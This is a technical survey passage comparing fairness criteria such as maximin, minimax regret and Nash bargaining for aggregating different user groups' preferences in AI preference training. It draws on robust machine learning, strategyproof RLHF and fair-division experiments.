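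Under maximin, the model gives the warning only 1% of the time if both groups get 0 without their preferred response. But a more realistic description might give A −99 without the warning and 0 with it, and B 10 without the warning and 9 with it. A still gains 99 from the warning and B still loses 1, but A is now always worse off than B, so under maximin the model gives the warning every time. Under minimax regret, it still omits the warning once in a hundred requests, which lowers A's average by 0.99 and raises B's by 0.01.

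A strong desire isn't the same as an urgent need, though. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon argues that other people still have a stronger duty to help him eat than to help him build. A developer who followed Scanlon would give weight to how a response affects people's health, money or safety, and not to how intensely they want it.

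In *What Is Equality?* (1981), Ronald Dworkin objects to equalising satisfaction. He imagines someone who deliberately cultivates expensive tastes and then needs more money than others to be equally satisfied. Dworkin thought it unfair to make others pay for those tastes. Maximin has the same problem. If A's members become fussier, so that a is worth only 1 to them instead of 9, the model gives them their favourite 50% of the time instead of 10%. Under minimax regret, the same change lowers their share from 90% to 50%.

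G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that some people can't help having expensive tastes, and that these people have a claim to compensation. The distinction between tastes people can help and tastes they can't is hard to apply to an assistant's users. A specialist who finds simple explanations useless didn't exactly choose that reaction, but isn't badly off because of it.

Robert Nozick described the opposite problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A "utility monster" gains so much from other people's sacrifices that maximising total utility would mean sacrificing everyone to it. Minimax regret offers little protection against this. Suppose nine ordinary groups each have a different favourite response, which they value at 1, and a tenth group values its own favourite at 99. Minimax regret gives the tenth group its favourite 99% of the time and each of the others about 0.1%. Kalai–Smorodinsky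 and Nash bargaining between groups both give every group 10%, while maximin gives the tenth group 0.1%.

Accepting the claim of people who need a medical warning doesn't commit anyone to accepting the monster's. But the two cases can have identical numbers, so none of the four criteria can distinguish them. The developer has to decide which claims to accept before calculating anything, much as Moulin treated radio stations differently depending on whether they met a need or a taste.

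Harmful wants are the clearest case of stakes that shouldn't count. Suppose help with harassing people is worth 99 to A and makes each victim worse off by 50. The victims may not be users, in which case no criterion would count them. Even if the developer lists them as a group, minimax regret sets the probability of helping, p, so that 99(1 − p) = 50p, and the model helps about 66% of the time. Maximising the two groups' average would mean helping every time. Harsanyi, who otherwise wanted to count everyone's preferences equally, excluded those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. A developer can do the same by allowing only policies that never give this help, which also removes it from A's optimum.

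### Caps, exclusions and rescaling

Removing harmful responses doesn't deal with groups whose extreme stakes are harmless. For those, the developer could change how regret is calculated. The table shows the resulting probability of a.

| Calculation | M = 9 | M = 99 | M = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimax regret | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Cap A's optimum at 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Cap the value of every response at 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
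| Divide each group's utilities by the square root of its optimum | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Divide each group's utilities by its optimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Capping only the optimum badly disadvantages a group whose best outcome is extreme. If outcome a is worth 99 to group A, the model can reach the capped target of 9 by giving a about 9% of the time, which leaves A with almost no measured regret. A group with 99 at stake then gets its favourite a tenth as often as a group with 9 at stake.

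Capping the value of every response avoids this, but it treats all responses above the cap as equally good. If a is worth 99 to A and a compromise is worth 9 to A and 0.4 to B, the developer would think that A lost nothing by getting the compromise instead of a, when A actually lost 90.

Full rescaling turns minimax regret into Kalai–Smorodinsky. Rescaling removes the influence of M, but A's optimum still affects the result through options like z. The square root is a compromise in which larger stakes count for more, but less than proportionally. There is no obvious reason to choose it over another power.

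The developer could also exclude some responses when calculating the optimum. Leaving out z restores the choice of y. This is reasonable if the developer would refuse to use z for reasons unrelated to the groups' utilities, such as safety. A rule that excludes any response worth nothing to some group would be arbitrary. It would exclude both a and b in the running example, but not a version of z worth 22 to A and 0.1 to B, which would have the same effect as z.

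It may be better to leave the stakes unchanged and guarantee everyone a minimum. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) maximise average welfare subject to a floor for each person or group. They measure welfare relative to what a person would get if the model chose at random between two responses. In the running example, B gets 0.5 from a random choice and could gain or lose up to 0.5. If nobody may lose more than a fifth of their largest possible gain, B can't fall below 0.4, and the best policy is p = 0.6 for any M above 1. If nobody may lose anything, only p = 0.5 is allowed.

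Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a policy with floors also maximises a weighted average in which people at their floor get extra weight. With M = 9 and groups of equal size, B would need nine times A's weight. Raising a common floor as far as possible leads to maximin.

A test of the method used 2,387 annotators' choices between chatbot responses. Without floors, the policy with the highest average welfare left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. Floors limited these losses, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of that decline came from protecting a small number of people.

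### How exaggeration pays

Moulin's point that groups can gain by misreporting their stakes also applies to minimax regret. Suppose A truthfully reports that a is worth 9, while b is really worth 1 but B can claim any value from 0.1 to 10. The table shows B's most useful claim and the true levels that result.

| Criterion | B's best claim | True levels if B is honest (A, B) | True levels if B lies (A, B) |
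|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare, equal groups | 10 | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Minimax regret | 10 | 8.1, 0.1 | 4.26, 0.53 |
| Maximin | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.10, 0.99 |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky | No claim helps | 4.5, 0.5 | 4.5, 0.5 |

A has the same incentives as B. If both groups must report their stakes on a scale from 1 to 100, each does best under minimax regret to answer 100, whatever the other says. Under maximin, each does best to answer 1. Either way, the developer ends up with p = 0.5, the Nash solution, and learns nothing about which group has more at stake.

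A group can also misreport through ordinary comparisons, exaggerating its preferences by always choosing its favourite or understating them by choosing more randomly. In the earlier example of a consistent and an inconsistent group, the inconsistent one could raise its share under minimax regret from 22% to 50% by choosing its favourite 95% of the time instead of 70%.

Another tactic is to lobby for extreme options. In the example with x, y and z, A gains 3 units under minimax regret or Kalai–Smorodinsky by getting the developer to consider z, even though the model never gives z. The tactic doesn't work under maximin or under a Nash product with fixed fallbacks.

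### Misreporting in bargaining

Under the Nash product and Kalai–Smorodinsky, a group can't gain by exaggerating its overall stakes, but it can gain by lying about how its options compare. In the example with the compromise, if B claimed that c was worth only 0.2 to it instead of 0.4, the model would give b more often. B's true level would rise from 0.5 to 0.625 under the Nash product and from 0.6 to about 0.65 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. But if B claimed that c was worth less than 0.1, the model would stop using c, and B would get 0.5 under either criterion.

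Economists have studied this tactic in the division of goods. According to *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that under the Nash solution, each person does best to claim the least concave utility they can, whatever the others claim. A utility is concave if each extra unit adds less than the one before. The result assumes that everyone knows how each person ranks the outcomes but not how strongly they prefer one to another. When there is only one good to divide, everyone makes this claim and gets an equal share.

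In the pie example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the cautious person, whose utility is the square root of their share, gets a third of the pie under the Nash solution and 38% under Kalai–Smorodinsky. By falsely claiming that every slice is worth the same to them, they would get half under either rule. Nobody can exaggerate more than this, because the model doesn't let anyone claim that later slices are worth more than earlier ones.

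B's lie about the compromise works in a similar way, because both liars hide how happy they would be with something in between. A person with a concave utility gets more than half the satisfaction from half the pie, so they are easy to please with a compromise.

If people can also lie about how they rank the outcomes, no single claim is best in every situation. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two people dividing several goods under a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. Under any of these rules, their lies can lead to the division that a market would produce if both started with equal incomes. The choice between the rules may therefore matter less when people misreport strategically.

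Kıbrıs extends Sobel's result to larger groups and to public goods. A public good is closer to a shared AI model, but the people in Kıbrıs's model pay for the good out of their own resources, and those who value it more pay more. Users of an assistant don't have to give anything up to get their favourite response, so the result offers little reassurance about them.

### Rules that make exaggeration pointless

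A rule is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, and neither is the method of Zhong and colleagues when it maximises average welfare. With the second method, a single dishonest annotator can reduce average welfare from near its maximum to almost nothing.

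The proof uses an annotator who disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about something that nobody cares about. For example, the responses this annotator likes might be the only formal ones. By claiming a huge preference for formality, the annotator can get those responses selected without opposing the others directly.

Preventing such lies completely can greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, only 1/k of the best average welfare. Suppose each of ten people has a personal favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. Letting a randomly chosen person decide is strategyproof, but that person picks their own favourite, so the average is 0.1 instead of the 0.99 the compromise would give.

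Kleine Buening and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how much weight each annotator puts on each feature of a response, such as length, and use the median weight for each feature. If five annotators' weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the last annotator claims 50 instead, the mean rises to 12 but the median is still 3. Like Zhong and colleagues' method, this one evaluates each policy cautiously when there is little data. Any remaining gain from lying shrinks as each annotator judges more examples, provided that those examples cover the possible policies well and the model can adjust each feature independently.

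A median is equally unresponsive to real strong preferences. In the earlier example, where 70% of people gain 1 and 30% lose 10, the median effect is a gain of 1, so this method would favour the harmful option, as the sign estimator would.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also look for strategyproof rules, but theirs count only which of two responses a person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggeration has no effect. One such rule lets a randomly chosen person decide each request. In the running example, this makes p equal to A's share of the users, however large M is.

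They prove that this random rule can fall arbitrarily far short of the best average welfare. The worst cases involve a small group with very strong wants and a large majority that mildly wants the opposite. For instance, if A makes up 5% of users and M is 99, the random rule chooses outcome a 5% of the time, for an average utility of 1.15. An even mixture would give 2.95, and always choosing a would give 4.95.

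Standard RLHF is close to these rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if annotators always choose the response they prefer, and the choices in training match those the model later faces, pooled training has the same average effect on each person as a vote on each choice. Under those conditions, it is also strategyproof. Because votes don't record how strongly people prefer a response, pooled training is hard to manipulate through exaggeration, but it also overlooks minorities with a lot at stake.

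Such minorities may be less common than the theory suggests. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They found that the random rule lost only a limited share of the best average welfare, because the worst-case pattern did not arise. But the researchers inferred how much people cared from how consistently those people chose, so they would have missed anyone who had a lot at stake but chose carelessly.

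## Noisy and hard-to-serve groups: evidence from robust machine learning

Machine learning researchers face a similar choice between levels and regrets when they train one predictor for several groups and some groups are harder to predict than others. A network of hospitals might want a single model that predicts disease at all of them, for example. Each group's result is a loss, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. Group-robust training makes the largest loss as small as possible:

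minimise, over models f, the largest of L₁(f), …, Lₙ(f)

This is maximin with losses in place of levels, and Ramesh and colleagues used it on preference data. Minimax regret training first subtracts Lᵢ*, the lowest loss that any allowed model could achieve for group i:

minimise, over models f, the largest of L₁(f) − L₁*, …, Lₙ(f) − Lₙ*

The subtraction matters because some loss is unavoidable. If a fair coin flip is scored as 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, which still has an average squared error of 0.25.

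### When one group is noisier

Two small examples in Agarwal and Zhang's *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) show how each method can go wrong. In the first, group 1's outcome is always 0.1, and group 2's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The researcher must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone.

| | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Regret of group 1 | Regret of group 2 |
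|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Predict 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group-robust training selects 0.6 over 0.3 because the largest group loss is 0.26 at 0.6 and 0.29 at 0.3. This lowers group 2's loss by 0.03 but raises group 1's by 0.21. Group 1's loss never affects the choice because group 2's is larger under both predictions, even though nearly all of group 2's loss comes from the coin flip. Minimax regret training selects 0.3, where the largest regret is 0.03 instead of 0.21.

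The problem remains even if the researcher can predict any number. Group-robust training selects 0.5, which is ideal for group 2 but leaves group 1 with a regret of 0.16. Minimax regret training selects 0.3, where both groups have a regret of 0.04.

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, found the same effect in a neural network trained to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, with four groups defined by hair colour and gender. They then repeated the test after replacing half of the labels in the two dark-haired groups with randomly chosen labels, which made about a quarter of those groups' labels wrong. The table shows each group's regret in percentage points of accuracy.

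| Group | Group-robust, original labels | Minimax regret, original labels | Group-robust, noisy labels | Minimax regret, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women | 8.07 | 8.01 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| Dark-haired men | 7.10 | 6.95 | 2.80 | 4.01 |
| Blond women | 6.77 | 6.77 | 14.56 | 6.77 |
| Blond men | 10.00 | 10.00 | 28.89 | 10.00 |

With the original labels, group-robust training and minimax regret training gave almost the same results. With noisy labels, group-robust training concentrated on the dark-haired groups, whose losses could not be reduced much, and the largest regret rose to 28.89 points. Under minimax regret training, the largest regret stayed at 10 points, and average accuracy was slightly higher (73.9% against 73.2%). The noise was artificial, and real groups may differ less in how noisy they are.

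### When minimax regret rejects a good trade

Agarwal and Zhang's second example favours the level criterion. In it, the researcher chooses among three models, and ε is an arbitrarily small positive number.

| | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Regret of group 1 | Regret of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε | 0 |

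Minimax regret training selects model 2. Switching to model 3 would save group 2 a loss of 0.5 and cost group 1 only ε, but it would raise the largest regret from 0.5 to 0.5 + ε. Group-robust training selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang call "arguably the right choice". (They write that group 1 has the larger regret under both models, but under model 2 the regrets are equal.)

This problem arises because minimax regret ignores every regret except the largest. Maximin likewise ignores every level except the lowest, which is why it favoured levels of 2 and 8 over levels of 1.9 and 100.

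Applying leximin to the regrets doesn't solve the problem. Leximin compares the largest regrets first, and 0.5 is smaller than 0.5 + ε, so it also selects model 2. It would select model 3 only if ε were exactly 0. The same limit applies to "lexicographic minimax fairness", which applies leximin to groups' errors. Emily Diana and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and Hastings and colleagues describe it.

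A more promising approach is to cap every group's regret and then minimise the average loss. Agarwal and Zhang mention an objective of this form, based on one interpretation of a method called invariant risk minimisation. When ε is very small, a cap of 0.55 allows both model 2 and model 3, and model 3 has the lower average loss. The researcher would have to justify the cap.

Randomising also helps in this example. Using model 1 about 45% of the time and model 3 otherwise lowers both regrets to about 0.27, so nobody would use model 2. But randomising doesn't remove the weakness in general. In the running example, minimax regret still rules out moving from p = 0.9 to p = 1, although A would gain nine times as much as B would lose.

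### Estimating each group's best result

Unlike group-robust training, minimax regret training requires knowing how well a model could do for each group. The obvious way to find out is to train a separate model for every group. In Hastings and colleagues' test with the original labels, minimax regret training took about twelve and a half hours, including seven and a half for the four separate models. Group-robust training took under five hours.

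Hastings and colleagues propose a method that avoids the separate models by training a second network to find patterns in the first network's errors. With squared loss, the method has the same goal as minimax regret training. It took seven and a half hours in total. With noisy labels, its largest regret was also 10 points, but with the original labels it did worse than both other methods. Hastings and colleagues report its largest regret there as 13.33 points, although their own figure for blond women is 15.28.

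Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, train the separate models and the shared one at the same time. They call regret "excess risk" to avoid confusion with online learning. Each round has four steps:

- Draw one example from each group.
- Use it to improve that group's own model slightly.
- Estimate each group's regret as the shared model's loss on the example minus the loss of the group's own model, and give more weight to groups with high regret.
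- Update the shared model using these weights.

At first, the groups' own models are poor, so their regrets look too small. Zhang, Bai and colleagues prove that this error shrinks quickly enough to do little harm. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the distance from the best possible result. They also describe a version for groups with unequal amounts of data, in which a group with few examples doesn't slow down learning for the others. The proofs assume convex losses, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than those near it. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption.

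In the running example, A's benchmark is too low if the best policy the developer finds for A is worth only 7 to A, although a policy worth 9 exists. A's measured regret is then 7 − 9p, which equals B's regret at p = 0.7. A's level falls from 8.1 to 6.3, and its true regret rises from 0.9 to 2.7. In general, if no benchmark is too low by more than e, the largest true regret is at most e above the minimum.

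Benchmarks can also be too high. A flexible model can memorise a few noisy examples, so if the researcher measures its loss on those same examples, the noise looks avoidable and the group's regret comes out too large. Both errors are most likely when a group is small, which is also when Mukherjee and colleagues found separate reward models unreliable. In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) prove a bound on the error of minimax regret training that depends on the size of the smallest group's sample, however much data the other groups have.

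### When groups need different models

Mo and colleagues also analyze what each method does when groups differ in how strongly an outcome depends on some factor. Suppose the best coefficients for three groups are 0, 9 and 10, and the factor has a variance of 1 in every group. A group's regret is then the squared distance between the chosen coefficient and the group's best one.

Minimax regret training selects 5, the midpoint between the extremes. Training on pooled data selects the average weighted by group size, about 6.3 for groups of equal size. The result of group-robust training depends on the noise in each group. If the unexplained variance is 110 in the first group and 1 in each of the others, it selects 0, and the other two groups have no influence on the result.

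Minimax regret is therefore insensitive to noise but very sensitive to unusual groups. If the third group's best coefficient were 30 instead of 10, the choice would move from 5 to 15, which is worse for both other groups. With several factors, the solution is the centre of the smallest circle (or sphere, in higher dimensions) that contains every group's best coefficients. Groups strictly inside it don't affect the result, however large they are.

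A third method maximises the smallest improvement over a common baseline, such as predicting no effect. This resembles maximin applied to gains over a fallback. If two groups have best coefficients of 2 and 4, the method selects 2, which leaves the second group with a regret of 4. Minimax regret selects 3, which gives each group a regret of 1. If any group's best coefficient is 0, no model can improve on the baseline for that group, so the method keeps everyone at the baseline.

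*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (Zhang, Huang and Imai, 2026) compares these methods using trials of microcredit, small loans intended to help poor households start businesses. The goal was one model that could predict how much microcredit would raise a person's profits in a new population, which might resemble any mixture of the trial sites. The estimated average gains were about $27 in Mexico, $0.18 in Mongolia, $54 in Bosnia and $104 in Morocco. The minimax regret model was a weighted average of the models for Mongolia and Morocco, the sites with the smallest and largest average gains.

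They first tested the methods on 12 artificial populations that mixed the four sites in different proportions. The table shows mean squared errors for some of these populations and each method's largest error over all 12.

| Population | Pooled data | Minimax regret | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the pooled data | 190 | 404 | 5,019 |
| Equal mix | 296 | 35 | 2,026 |
| Mostly Mongolia | 1,102 | 687 | 497 |
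| Mostly Morocco | 214 | 515 | 5,418 |
| **Largest of all 12** | **1,102** | **687** | **5,418** |

Minimax regret had a lower error than pooling in nine of the 12 populations, and its largest error was 38% lower than pooling's. Pooling did better when the population resembled the pooled data, in which Morocco had the most participants. All 12 populations were mixtures of the sites, as the method assumes.

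The researchers then held out each site in turn, which should have been a harder test. The largest error they report is 1,806 for minimax regret and 2,278 for pooling, although pooling did better for Mexico and Bosnia. But these figures don't seem to fit the site estimates. With Mongolia held out, the reported error for minimax regret is only 44. The other sites' models predicted gains of at least $9.57, while Mongolia's own model predicted at most $0.62, so the error should be at least 80 unless the other sites' models predict much smaller gains for Mongolians. The reported errors look more like distances from a blend of all four sites, so the second test adds little to the first.

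Neither test included group-robust training. That method's loss depends on how much the benefit of loan access varies between similar people, which nobody can observe directly because each person either gets access or doesn't. This unknown variation cancels out of regret, as the unknown zero point does with preference data.

### Uncertain rewards in preference training

Researchers have also applied regret to errors in the reward model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the learned scores differ from the true ones by at most δ in total for each prompt. They choose the policy whose largest regret over all true scores within this limit is smallest. The level-based alternative maximises the policy's lowest possible average score.

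Suppose three responses have learned scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ is 0.5. The level-based policy uses each of the first two responses half the time, because any response it used more often might be overrated. The regret-based policy makes more use of the learned ranking, choosing the first response 70% of the time and the second 30%. If the second response were really worth 1.3, this policy would average 1.09, a regret of 0.21. The regret would be the same if the first were really worth 1.5.

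Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a model with half a billion parameters and scored the results with a separate reward model. Averaged over five runs, the score rose by at most 1.43 points with the regret-based method, 1.27 with the standard algorithm it builds on and 0.79 with the level-based method. A simpler regret-based version reached 1.17. The better version smooths the calculation and allows for larger errors as the model moves away from its starting point, so its gain depends partly on these details. The researchers also tuned their settings with a stronger reward model, which may have helped their method in the final test.

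The method doesn't address conflicts between groups, because it averages all users into one score per response. With equal groups in the running example, the average scores are 4.5 for a and 0.5 for b. The method would choose a every time unless δ was above 4, and B would get nothing. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also concerns a different problem, which is how models perform on tasks unlike those in their training data. Its robust versions of RLHF and DPO improved this performance in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

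### One predictor for every group

The goal of multi-group learning is a single predictor that does nearly as well for every group as the best model for that group alone. In other words, every regret should be close to zero. Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona showed in 2021 that this is possible for many kinds of loss, even when groups overlap. A simple procedure has three steps:

- Train one model on everyone.
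- Look for a group that some other allowed model would serve better by at least ε.
- Add a rule that uses the better model for members of that group, then search again until no such group remains.

Each correction lowers the loss for the whole population by at least ε times the group's share. If losses run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.05 and every group makes up at least a tenth of the population, each correction lowers the overall loss by at least 0.005, so the procedure ends after at most 200 corrections. A correction may harm an overlapping group, but a later one can repair the harm, and the corrections can't cycle because each one lowers the overall loss.

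This works because the predictor takes each person's group memberships as input, and because a person in two groups still has only one outcome. A woman who smokes has the same health whether the researcher counts her as a woman or as a smoker.

The first condition fails when groups want incompatible things and the developer can't tell the groups apart. Users from A and B can send the same request and want different responses, so every correction for one group harms the other. In the running example, the larger regret therefore can't fall below 0.9 unless the model's response can depend on the user's group.

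The same limit applies to predictions if the model's input doesn't identify the group. In an artificial test by Hastings and colleagues, outcomes averaged x² in half the groups and x² + 1 in the other half. A model given only x can do no better than the curve halfway between them, where every group has a regret of 0.25. The x² groups were much noisier, and group-robust training moved the model towards their curve, which made predictions worse for the other groups.

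### From prediction errors to conflicting preferences

A reward model predicts people's choices, so the findings about noise apply directly to its training. In an earlier example, one group of annotators picked its favourite response 95% of the time and another 70% of the time. Even a model that predicts these probabilities exactly has an average log loss of about 0.20 for the first group and 0.61 for the second. The method of Ramesh and colleagues would keep giving the second group more weight, although the model's predictions for that group could not improve. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss would correct this.

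When a developer chooses a policy, the closest parallel to unavoidable prediction loss is a limit on how well any policy can serve a group, as when the model handles the group's language badly. Unlike an unpredictable coin, an assistant that can't write well in people's language leaves them worse off. The prediction results don't show whether a developer should disregard that disadvantage.

Agarwal and Zhang's examples also support minimax regret less than they seem to. If both groups count equally, minimising the average loss selects the 0.3 prediction in the first example and model 3 in the second, which are the choices Agarwal and Zhang favour. The first example is thus an argument against the level criterion, but it doesn't show that minimax regret is better than minimising the average loss.

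Finally, prediction losses usually have a unit common to all groups, such as dollars of profit or percentage points of accuracy, so researchers can compare regrets after subtracting each group's unavoidable loss. Utilities learned from choices have no such unit, so subtracting each group's optimum isn't enough to make the groups' regrets comparable.

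## Costs and judgements of fairness: evidence from fair division

Fair division is the study of how to share goods or burdens between people with different wants. Researchers have proved how much a fair rule can reduce total utility, and have run experiments on which divisions people consider just.

### How much fairness can cost

The price of fairness is the fraction of the highest possible total utility that a developer gives up by following a fair rule. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced the term in 2011, as *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) explains. They calculated upper bounds for maximin and for proportional fairness, which here means maximising the Nash product with every fallback at 0. For n groups, the bounds are

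Nash product: 1 − (2√n − 1) / n

Maximin: 1 − 4n / (n + 1)²

The bounds assume that all utilities are on one scale, that no policy puts a group below 0, that the developer can mix policies freely, and that every group has the same optimum.

| Number of groups | Nash product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |

A small example reaches the maximin bound for two groups. Suppose response a is worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, and response b is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. Always giving response a produces a total of 1.5. Under maximin, the model gives response a two thirds of the time, each group gets 0.67, and the total falls by 11.1% to 1.33.

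The loss in the total can be much larger with ten groups, because a few isolated groups can take most of the responses away from a large bloc. Suppose five groups all like the same response, and each of the other five likes only a response of its own. Maximin uses each of the six responses one sixth of the time, which leaves the total 67% below the highest possible. The Nash product uses the shared response half the time, which leaves the total 40% below the highest possible.

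The maximin bound is exact for any number of groups, and the Nash bound is exact when the number is a perfect square. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) derives exact bounds for the remaining cases, including groups with unequal optima. For two groups with equal optima, the price of fairness under the Nash product is at most about 6.7%, slightly below the original bound.

Minimax regret and maximin select the same policy under the assumption that every group has the same optimum, so the losses they cause differ only when the optima differ. The next table shows the loss in the running example when response a is worth M to A.

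| M | Minimax regret | Nash product and Kalai–Smorodinsky | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.4 | 17% | 29% | 41% |
| 9 | 9% | 44% | 80% |
| 99 | 1% | 49% | 98% |

In this example, minimax regret lowers the total by at most about 17% for any M, while the loss under maximin approaches 100% as M grows. But at M = 99, minimax regret keeps the loss small only because it leaves B with almost nothing. The price of fairness counts every departure from the highest total as a loss, so a developer can use it to measure how much a rule lowers the total, but not to judge whether that loss is justified.

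All the bounds describe worst cases. In the random simulations by Aziz and colleagues, the Nash product cost only 2% to 12% on average.

### From dividing goods to sharing a model

Much of the Nash product's reputation comes from problems in which each person receives a share of the goods. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues describe its guarantees in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*. If the goods are divisible, maximising the product is efficient and nobody prefers anyone else's share. If the goods are indivisible, such as a house and a car, the result is still efficient, and any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the envied person's share.

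Freedom from envy can't test whether a policy is fair when everyone shares that policy. A and B face the same mixture of responses, so neither can envy the other's, even if the model always gives response a and B gets nothing from it. Efficiency still applies, as do the guarantee that each of n people gets at least 1/n of their best possible result and the core's stronger protection for coalitions.

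The guarantee for indivisible goods carries over to one kind of shared model. Suppose the developer must choose one default response for each of several kinds of request, and two groups disagree about all of them. Giving a group its preferred default is then like giving it an item. If three defaults are worth 10, 1 and 1 to each group, maximizing the Nash product gives one group the first default and the other group the remaining two. The second group gets only 2 out of a possible 12, yet the guarantee holds because that group would not envy the first if the most valuable default were left out. The guarantee is therefore weak when one default matters much more than the others. With three or more groups, the comparison with goods fails because one default can please several groups at once.

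### Needs and tastes

None of this shows which rule people think is fair. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked young men and women how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. In the versions about needs, both want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets a smaller amount, equal for both fruits. In the versions about tastes, the same numbers are what each would pay per pound.

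Respondents picked one of five divisions. One split everything equally, and the other four gave Smith all the avocados but differed in how many grapefruit Jones got. The table shows how many grapefruit Jones gets under each of four rules and the percentage of respondents who chose that division. The equal-regret calculations were not in the original study.

| Smith's benefit from each fruit | Respondents | Equal levels | Equal fractions of optimum | Highest total | Equal regrets |
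|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need, 50 mg | 163 | 8 (82%) | 8 (82%) | 12 (2%) | 8 (82%) |
| Need, 20 mg | 146 | 4 (82%) | 8 (7%) | 12 (3%) | 10 (not offered) |
| Need, 9.1 mg | 52 | 2 (38%) | 8 (6%) | 12 (12%) | 11 (not offered) |
| Taste, 50 cents | 122 | 8 (28%) | 8 (28%) | 12 (35%) | 8 (28%) |
| Taste, 20 cents | 102 | 4 (6%) | 8 (28%) | 12 (47%) | 10 (not offered) |

When Smith gets 50 mg from each fruit, he and Jones could each get at most 1,200 mg, so equal levels and equal regrets lead to the same division. The divisions differ when Smith gets only 20 mg from each fruit. Equal levels then give each person 400 mg, while equal regrets give Jones 1,000 mg and Smith 280 mg, each 200 mg short of the most he could get. Yaari and Bar-Hillel didn't offer the equal-regret division, which would give Jones 10 grapefruit, but only 10% of respondents chose to give him 8 or more. For needs, most people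 clearly preferred equal levels to equal fractions, and there is little sign that they would have preferred equal regrets.

Support for maximin fell to 38% when Smith got only 9.1 mg from each fruit. Raising Smith to 200 mg would then reduce Jones from a possible 1,200 mg to 200 mg. Another 27% of respondents gave Jones half the grapefruit and Smith the other half and all the avocados. Many people therefore seem to accept maximin until it greatly reduces what the other person gets, and none of the standard criteria reflects this pattern.

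For tastes, hardly anyone chose equal levels once Smith's benefit fell to 20 cents. Three quarters of respondents gave Jones either 8 or 12 grapefruit, on either side of the 10 that minimax regret recommends. They might have liked 10, or they might simply have cared about equal fractions or the highest total. (The Nash product with fallbacks of 0 also gives Jones all 12.)

Yaari and Bar-Hillel considered it a major shortcoming that none of these rules can distinguish needs from tastes. The results fit the distinction that Moulin and Scanlon drew on philosophical grounds. The results also suggest that a developer shouldn't expect people to favour the same criterion for medical warnings and summary length.

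### Equal levels against equal concessions

Bargaining experiments show what people will agree to when their own money is at stake, which isn't quite the same as what they think is fair. Some of these experiments test equal levels directly against equal concessions. In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen had 60 male students bargain in pairs in the 1970s, with ten pairs in each of three conditions. The table shows how many cents each rule would give each player. The column for equal regrets is again an addition.

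| Condition | Equal levels | Equal regrets | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | All ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide $1 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Divide $1, first player limited to 60 | 50, 50 | 30, 70 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2 to the first player and 1 to the second | 40, 40 | 80, 20 | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

The 60-cent limit tests whether people measure concessions from the best outcome each player could have had. No pair did, although the second player could have pointed out that an equal split meant giving up 50 cents while the first player gave up only 10. The chips test Nash's scale independence, under which the players should divide the chips equally whatever each chip is worth. Nydegger and Owen expected this, but every pair equalised the money instead, even though equal regrets would have given them 100 cents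 in total rather than 80.

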